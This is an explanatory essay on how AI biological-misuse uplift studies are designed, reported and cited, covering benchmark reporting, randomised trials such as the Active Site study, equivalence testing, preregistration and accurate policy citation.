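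One missing detail made a model look less capable than it was. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with a single right answer per question, and o3 tied with its predecessor, o1, at 59 percent. A reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. (SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.)

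The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption to their chart, so anyone who copies the chart without the caption will overstate how well Gemini did against the experts.

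Gupta and colleagues slightly misattribute the audit, crediting STREAM itself with finding that "no single model report" satisfied its criteria. The STREAM team had tried the criteria on several reports to check that the wording was clear, but the detailed audit came later and covered three. The claim is true of those three, which are now several generations old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

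### Models and users that keep changing

The first version of STREAM doesn't cover human uplift studies, so the audit didn't score Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, which reported a "±" without explaining what it meant. An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on these studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. It recommends that researchers report how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they recruited participants, and what the study was too small to show.

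Paskov and colleagues asked 16 researchers similar questions in the summer of 2025 and grouped their answers into nine problems. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, although the team had approached more, so the answers mostly describe trials run by universities and research institutes.

The model can change during the trial, and this is the problem with the least precedent in other fields. Drug companies don't alter a pill halfway through a study. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product instead of one model. If only some participants get the update, the comparison becomes less reliable. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, but researchers can't require them to.

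Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. If each model raises novices' success rate by four percentage points over the last, researchers can truthfully report a small change each time, even though five generations add 20 points. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.

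Users' skill with AI is harder to hold constant. An interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Another interviewee pointed out that researchers often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but someone deciding whether to release an open-weight model needs to know how well people will use it years later. They will understate the risk of misuse if they rely on a short trial to tell them that.

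Participants in the control group can also cheat by using AI at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves. Suppose a fifth of the control group in the radio trial secretly used chatbots and benefited as much as the group given AI. A true gain of 10 points would then appear as a gain of 8. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they had ways to limit this, including restricted laptops and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to cheating without penalty.

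These are some of the practices that the two sets of interviews support, with the error each one mainly reduces:

| Practice | Error reduced | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Include an internet-only group | Overclaiming | AI gets credit for what people could do anyway |
| Monitor the control group's devices | Underclaiming | Secret AI use narrows the gap |
| Train participants to use AI | Underclaiming | Participants use AI less well than a determined attacker would |
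| Test a model without safeguards | Underclaiming | Refusals hide what the model can do |
| Hide from graders who used AI | Both | Graders' expectations affect the scores |
| Fix the model version | Both | Readers attribute the result to the wrong model |

If only the AI group receives training, the trainers may accidentally teach that group some biology, and the trial would then overstate what AI contributed. *STREAM* advises researchers to consider training both groups.

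### Thirty-three guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) adapts rules from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering into 33 guidelines, which range from recruitment to data sharing. The guidelines follow from five questions: whether the study measured what it claims to, whether AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, how certain it is, and whether other people can check it.

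The most useful part of the guidelines for policymakers is probably a template for stating a result. Filled in for the Active Site trial, it would read roughly like this: "Among novices attempting laboratory tasks related to building a virus, access to mid-2025 AI models multiplied the rate of completing all three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires additional evidence." The wording is awkward, but it would be hard to turn into a headline in either direction. Nobody could fill in the template for the MIT classroom exercise, because it had no comparison group. Under the guidelines, being unable to fill in the template is a typical sign of overclaiming.

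A more debatable recommendation is to require a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. This reduces false alarms, but a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold has only about a 50 percent chance at the stricter one. Restoring the 80 percent chance takes about 70 percent more participants. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. At the stricter threshold, a simple two-group trial would need roughly 330 to 590 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting effects of that size. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

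That strictness makes more sense for a company's advertising claim that its chatbot raises workers' productivity than for tests of dangerous abilities. The guidelines soften the rule by asking researchers to report exact p-values and to grade the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of passing or failing it. A company that cleared a model because p was 0.02 would be misusing the guidelines.

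Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their developers acknowledge. The developers also doubt that a lighter version would work, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Good randomisation, for example, doesn't fix a trial that tests the wrong task. But a small team that can't meet all 33 guidelines may decide not to run a study, which would be a loss.

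Small studies can still aim for the step-by-step description that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. The Los Alamos team found that a protocol it was developing had "low resolving power", and it is much better to discover such a problem with ten participants than with several hundred. Detailed records can also show why a trial found nothing, as the Active Site transcripts did in a later review.

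### Deciding before the results come in

*Preregistration* means filing a dated plan for a study before seeing its results. It mainly prevents overclaiming, since a team that measures twenty outcomes can usually find an impressive one. It also stops a company from picking out the most reassuring outcome. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its main outcome in 2024, it could have avoided much of the argument with Gary Marcus.

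Hong and colleagues registered the Active Site trial before participants began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when researchers learn which results belong to which group. Registering both at the start would have been slightly better, but the plan still predates any comparison between the groups, so readers can distinguish the planned result from the more favourable estimate that came later.

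Gupta and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results would confirm a risk and which would only be *screening signals*, meaning reasons to investigate further. This prevents critics from presenting a signal as a confirmed risk, and companies from downgrading an unwelcome result to a signal after seeing it.

Recording forecasts before a study also helps, because people tend to remember having expected a surprising result. Forecasts collected before the Active Site results showed that most experts had expected more novices to succeed, which is why METR considers the trial so informative. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed also asking experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how closely its task resembles the real danger and what each possible result would mean. A legislator who had agreed beforehand that a gain of 15 percentage points would justify stricter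 rules would find it awkward to dismiss such a gain later, and an advocate who had accepted the task as realistic couldn't easily call it unrealistic after a null result.

### How to show that an effect is small

Most trials, including Active Site's, are *superiority* trials, designed to detect whether AI helps. To support a claim that any benefit is small, researchers need the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Researchers set the limit for this test in advance and call it the *smallest effect of interest*.

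Suppose the town council decides, before a new radio trial, that chatbots would matter if they raised beginners' success by at least 10 percentage points. This time there are 600 beginners, 300 in each group. In the control group 90 people succeed (30 percent), and in the chatbot group 96 do (32 percent), so the estimated gain is 2 points. Its standard error is

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 300 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 300) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

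The estimate is 8 points below the council's limit, and 8 / 3.8 is about 2.1 standard errors. If the true gain were 10 points, a trial would produce an estimate this low only about 2 percent of the time. The council can therefore reject a gain of 10 points or more at the usual 5 percent level. It can't reject a gain of 5 points, which would produce an estimate of 2 or lower about 21 percent of the time. The accurate conclusion is "no gain as large as 10 points", not "no gain". (A full equivalence test would also check that chatbots don't lower success by 10 points, but for misuse only the upper limit matters.)

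The original sixty-person trial could not have supported this conclusion even if nine people had succeeded in each group, because the upper limit for the gain would still have been about 19 percentage points. If chatbots make no difference, researchers need about 260 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 10-point gain, and about 1,040 per group for the same chance of ruling out a 5-point gain.

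Equivalence tests reduce underclaiming only if the limit is sensible. With a limit of 35 percentage points, the sixty-person trial would have passed, and a company could have announced that it had "demonstrated no material uplift". The limit should be the smallest gain that would change a decision, and someone other than the company should approve it. It also matters whether the limit is set in points or as a ratio. The Active Site results are good evidence against a gain of 15 points but don't rule out a doubling, because doubling a success rate of 6.6 percent adds less than 7 points.

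The stricter threshold of 0.005 would make a claim of safety harder to establish here, the opposite of its effect in a superiority trial. The council's result, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet it.

### A trial every six months

A METR post by someone who helped to run the Active Site trial gives unusually concrete figures for the cost of good evidence. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Benchmarks are not necessarily cheaper. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks within months, and the benchmarks can then no longer rule out much.

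Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial for each. METR proposes large trials about every six months, with several models in each, and benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether benchmark scores mean what people assume. At the same price per trial, two a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could easily afford between them.

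According to METR, the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, especially good operations staff. The post also advertises jobs at Active Site, so METR has a reason to emphasise hiring, but the claim fits the figures. If each trial still took a year to prepare, running two a year would require two full teams, although METR expects preparation to get faster. Adding another model for participants to use requires little extra once they are in the laboratory, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate group of participants for each one.

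The proposal also depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. METR thinks a few months of higher risk from a hosted model may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but acknowledges that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to take place before release.

METR also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to consider in advance which results would make them switch the safeguards on. Otherwise a company that gets an alarming result may need months to build filters, and will have a strong incentive to explain the result away.

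### Good reports of poor tests

A company could get full marks on STREAM for a poor test, such as a written exam on radio repair, as long as it described the exam thoroughly. STREAM acknowledges this and warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Similarly, a company can meet the timing criterion by disclosing that its staff had one day to consider the results, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't give the staff more time.

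Hazardous detail is a smaller obstacle to reporting than companies sometimes suggest. They can black out the name of a pathogen in an example question and still show how difficult the question is. If they can't publish something safely, STREAM allows them to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it in the report. Embedded evaluators could do the same. But a statement that an institute "reviewed our methods" is of little use unless the company specifies what the institute checked. The Active Site team had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised it. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and wrote that funders had no authority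 over the design.

Independent checking also requires qualified people who had no part in the work, and there are few of them. "The AI uplift world, it's still kind of small", one researcher told Paskov and colleagues. The people who audited the three company reports had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. They reduced the problem by publishing their reasons and inviting the companies to object, but a second audit by people with no stake in STREAM would be more convincing.

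## Standards for citing the studies

The STREAM checklist covers a company's report but not the speeches that cite it, so a company can meet every criterion and its results can still be misquoted. Medicine and climate science have spent decades developing ways to describe evidence accurately. Some of their methods would help with AI misuse studies, although none has a strong record of changing how people write.

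### How often citations are wrong

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations in medical writing with their sources. They estimated that 16.9 percent of the citations were wrong. About half of the errors were major, usually because the source didn't support the claim at all. The rate had not improved in 40 years, and prestigious journals did only slightly better than others.

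Policy documents seem to do worse. Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence*, checked 236 statements in ten UK government documents on mental health. They found major errors in 45 and minor errors, such as generalising too far, in another 50. They had to skip a substantial number of other documents because those had no references at all. In the United States, Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues, in *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, checked a government report on children's health. (This is David Marcus, not the Gary Marcus who criticised OpenAI's statistics.)

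| Documents | Citations fully accurate |
|---|---|
| Medical literature | 83% |
| Major psychology journals | 81% |
| Court briefs by the American Psychological Association | 73% |
| UK mental health policy documents | 60% |
| Make America Healthy Again report | 49% |

The ranking is rough because the audits used different rules and because David Marcus and colleagues chose the report they audited after news that it cited studies that didn't exist. None of the audits covered AI, but Hui and colleagues' categories would fit AI policy papers well. Hui and colleagues count a reference as *indirect* if it leads only to another document that cites the evidence, and as *inaccessible* if readers can't get the source. The six "forthcoming" footnotes in the UK government's 2023 paper would have counted as inaccessible.

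Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read what they cite, avoid citing original research through reviews, and never cite from an abstract. Following the last rule would have prevented some of the trouble with the MIT exercise, whose abstract was much bolder than its methods section. But people have given this advice for years without measurable effect, so advice alone probably won't be enough.

### Words for uncertainty

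Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* defines certainty in a review as how sure one can be that an estimate is close to the true effect. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision and *indirectness*, a mismatch between what a study tested and what readers want to know.

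*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives reviewers standard phrases for each level of certainty in the evidence. If a treatment appears to have a large effect, reviewers write that it "results in" a large change when certainty is high, "likely results in" one when certainty is moderate, and "may result in" one when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

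Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome separately, which is useful for misuse studies. A reviewer might rate the study in which novices with AI did much better on written biology tasks as moderate certainty for written answers, and write that AI "likely" improves them. The same study is such indirect evidence about the ability to make a weapon that its rating for that outcome would be very low.

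Another GRADE rule is less suitable for misuse studies. Santesso and colleagues tell reviewers to judge the size of an effect from the best estimate and to let the certainty rating account for the width of the interval. In the Active Site trial, almost the same share of novices completed the core tasks with AI as without it. If a reviewer rated the certainty as low, the standard phrase would be that AI "may result in little to no difference". That leaves out that the trial couldn't exclude a doubling. Anyone who uses these phrases for misuse studies should therefore add the upper end of the interval.

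It is also unclear how well the phrases work. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, mostly specialists in research methods, and asked whether the wording was acceptable, not what they understood by it. Some respondents complained that "may" could also mean "may not". In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues noted that much had been written about GRADE but there had been few systematic evaluations of it.

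The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. *Confidence*, from very low to very high, describes the quality of the evidence and how much scientists agree. *Likelihood* gives a probability, where "likely" means more than 66 percent and "very likely" more than 90 percent.

Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested them on people in 24 countries. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, summarises this and related research: readers take high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC means, and low ones to be higher. IPCC authors don't fully follow the scale either, as Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) found in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*.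 (Their own paper gives the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10 percent, when it should be below 1 percent.)

Printing numerical ranges beside probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 percent on average when the statements had only words, and by 66 percent when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped little, and in an earlier experiment with IPCC statements, people had opened such a table only one time in eight.

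Budescu (2016) urged the IPCC to pair probability words with numbers and to let authors narrow the range where the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". AI report writers could do the same. They should also avoid mixing GRADE's terms with the IPCC's, because "likely" means moderate certainty in GRADE and a probability above 66 percent in the IPCC's scale.

### A minimum citation

*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical reviews, recommends stating the certainty of evidence wherever results appear, including in the abstract. One of its examples fits the effect, the interval, and the numbers of studies and participants into a single pair of brackets. A citation of an uplift study can be nearly as short. This reference proposes that it include:

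- the AI model and the date of the study
- who took part, and how many
- what the comparison group used
- what the researchers measured
- the estimate and its interval
- who ran the study and who paid for it

For the Active Site trial, a footnote might read: "Active Site, 2025. Funders include the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum. Of the 77 novices who had mid-2025 AI models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed three laboratory tasks related to building a virus, compared with 6.6 percent of the 76 who had only the internet (ratio 0.79, 95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62)."

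The citation should also note any missing details. For Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, it would include "eight to ten people per group" and "meaning of '±' not stated", and for the MIT exercise, "no comparison group".

The funder matters partly because some studies are never published. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises reviewers to suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. Much of the evidence on AI misuse comes from such studies. Readers should know when a company could have withheld an unfavorable result.

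A study's date matters most in legislation, because a bill's findings can stay in the law for decades, while the study's result may be out of date within a year. A bill that cites a study should name the models the study tested, so that later readers don't mistake the result for a permanent fact about AI.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The following table gives the strongest statement of risk and the strongest statement of safety that each kind of evidence can support alone. *X* stands for a number from the study. The table is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested whether it improves citations.

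| Evidence | Strongest statement of risk | Strongest statement of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No study | "Nobody has tested this." | "Nobody has tested this." |
| Expert probing | "Experts got dangerous information from the model." | "Experts failed to get it in *X* hours." |
| Benchmark | "The model outscored experts on written questions." | "The model scored below experts on written questions." |
| People using AI, no control group | "Some people using AI completed the task." | "Nobody using AI completed the task." |
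| Controlled trial, interval includes zero and a large gain | "AI may have helped by as much as *X*." | "The trial found no clear gain but could have missed one of *X*." |
| Controlled trial, whole interval above zero | "AI helped these people with this task, by *X* to *X*." | "The gain was probably no larger than *X*." |
| Controlled trial that rules out a gain chosen in advance | "A gain smaller than *X* is still possible." | "AI probably did not help with this task by *X* or more." |
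| Safeguards that a company added as a precaution | "The company could not rule out the ability." | "The company has not shown that the model has the ability." |
| Records of misuse | "People have tried to use AI for this." | "Nobody has publicly reported a case." |

Each statement also needs to name the model and give the date. The table has no row for "AI enables terrorists to make biological weapons" or for "AI does not help terrorists", because no single study covers every model, user and step. Someone could argue for either claim by combining several kinds of evidence, but they would have to show their reasoning.

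The table also limits how companies describe their own decisions. For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability. A label such as "High (precautionary)" would have been harder to misquote.

### Two sentences rewritten

In a release about his bill on AI and public health, Senator Ted Budd's office (2025) wrote that an MIT study had found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". The office used the same sentence in an undated release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, about the two bills that he and Senator Markey introduced in July 2023. Budd therefore seems to have cited the study in support of the legislation from the start, although Markey did not mention it in his own release that July.

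A more accurate version would be: "In a one-hour MIT exercise reported in 2023, three groups that included students without science training used chatbots, which pointed them to published information about obtaining viruses. No group tried the task without a chatbot."

Both versions are 32 words long. The new one adds the length of the exercise, its date, what the chatbots did, and the fact that a comparison was missing. It is also much less alarming, because it leaves out the image of untrained people developing viruses. The senators could restore some of the force by adding a judgment of their own that a critic of the exercise would have trouble rebutting: "Nobody knows yet how much chatbots help, and the government should prepare before it finds out."

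The 2025 release also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". In the table, this is closest to expert probing. The report was more recent than the MIT exercise and suggested that a popular new model had weak safeguards, but it didn't show that anyone could have carried out the instructions.

The second sentence is from Zoe Lofgren's August 2024 letter about SB 1047. In the version House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She could have written, "Nobody has publicly reported an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, but researchers have barely tested whether current models would help attackers."

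This wording is only two words longer than the original, and it distinguishes a lack of attacks from a lack of research, which "little scientific evidence" does not. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* also fails to distinguish them when it calls the harms "entirely theoretical", which could mean either that nobody has caused them yet or that nobody could.

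Lofgren's version no longer contrasts with the "ample evidence" she saw for other risks, so it doesn't imply that the bill targeted the wrong risks. But it does support her request for further study. Scott Wiener could have accepted the same sentence and argued that the lack of testing was a reason to require tests. They would then have been debating what to do when nobody knows the answer, which was their real disagreement.

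### Who could check the citations

Committee staff are probably in the best position, because legislators read their analyses before voting. They wouldn't have to check everything. In documents like those Hui and colleagues studied, about 19 percent of citations had major errors. Someone who checked ten citations at random would find at least one major error 88 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.191)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

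The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but some documents have many more than others. Staff analyses need checking too, since the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 misdescribed the MIT exercise.

Legislative research services, such as the Congressional Research Service, could keep a short public summary of each frequently cited study and update it when a better study appears. They can't control what a senator puts in a press release, but the summaries would give staff in a hurry something accurate to copy.

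Report reviewers need to see the final text. The California report's mistake about Claude Opus 4, which reversed Anthropic's statement about safeguards, was in material the working group added after public comments on the draft. Baethge and Jergas also mention late revisions as a source of errors. One person could be responsible for opening every footnoted source in the final text.

Baethge and Jergas suggest that journals try requiring authors to sign a statement that their citations are accurate. That would have limited effect here, because many misuse studies are company reports or preprints. Journalists can reach more readers, and the most useful question they can ask is what the AI group was compared with. Outside groups could also help. The Institute for Government and Sense about Science have spot-checked how openly UK departments presented their evidence, and Hui and colleagues needed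 only two main reviewers for their audit.

AI systems can also compare a claim with its source far faster than a person can. Baethge and Jergas list this as an option for editors and reviewers, but warn that careless use of AI in writing may create new errors. A person should still read the source passage before accusing anyone of misquoting it.

### Objections to stricter citation

Both rewrites are about as long as the originals, which matters because legislators and reporters often have room for only one line. The full citation can go in a footnote. A witness with ten seconds could summarise the Active Site trial by saying, "Nine of 153 beginners finished, five without AI and four with it, which is too few to tell whether AI helped." That is easier to follow than "no statistically significant uplift" and much harder to misuse.

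A more serious objection is that strict rules favour inaction, because alarming claims about new technology will usually rest on weak evidence. This is partly true if people disregard any claim that hasn't been proven. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* makes a similar complaint about the IPCC and recommends that it routinely use "more likely than not", a standard familiar from the courts. AI companies and report writers could use that phrase too, for example when a company thinks a model has probably crossed a threshold but can't be sure.

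The rules in the table limit claims about a study but leave open how to respond to a risk. GRADE also treats the two separately. Weak evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, according to a summary of recent GRADE guidance from the health network HIFA (2025). MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes the exceptions as cases in which a panel would have little to regret if its advice turned out to be wrong, such as recommending a treatment that may save lives in an emergency. Screening DNA orders would fit that description better than a permanent ban on open-weight models. The rules also apply to people who argue for inaction, who can't cite a small null result as proof of safety.

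The last objection, that readers ignore hedged language, is partly supported by research. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50 percent chance and another at least 75 percent. Wintle and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers understand the intended probability better when the sentence itself includes numbers than when it relies on adverbs or a separate table. Even then, readers' ranges overlapped the intended ones by only two-thirds, and the participants were members of the public, not legislators. A caveat is more likely to survive if writers make it part of the finding. A speechwriter can cut "may" without anyone noticing, but can't easily remove the comparison from "five without AI and four with it."
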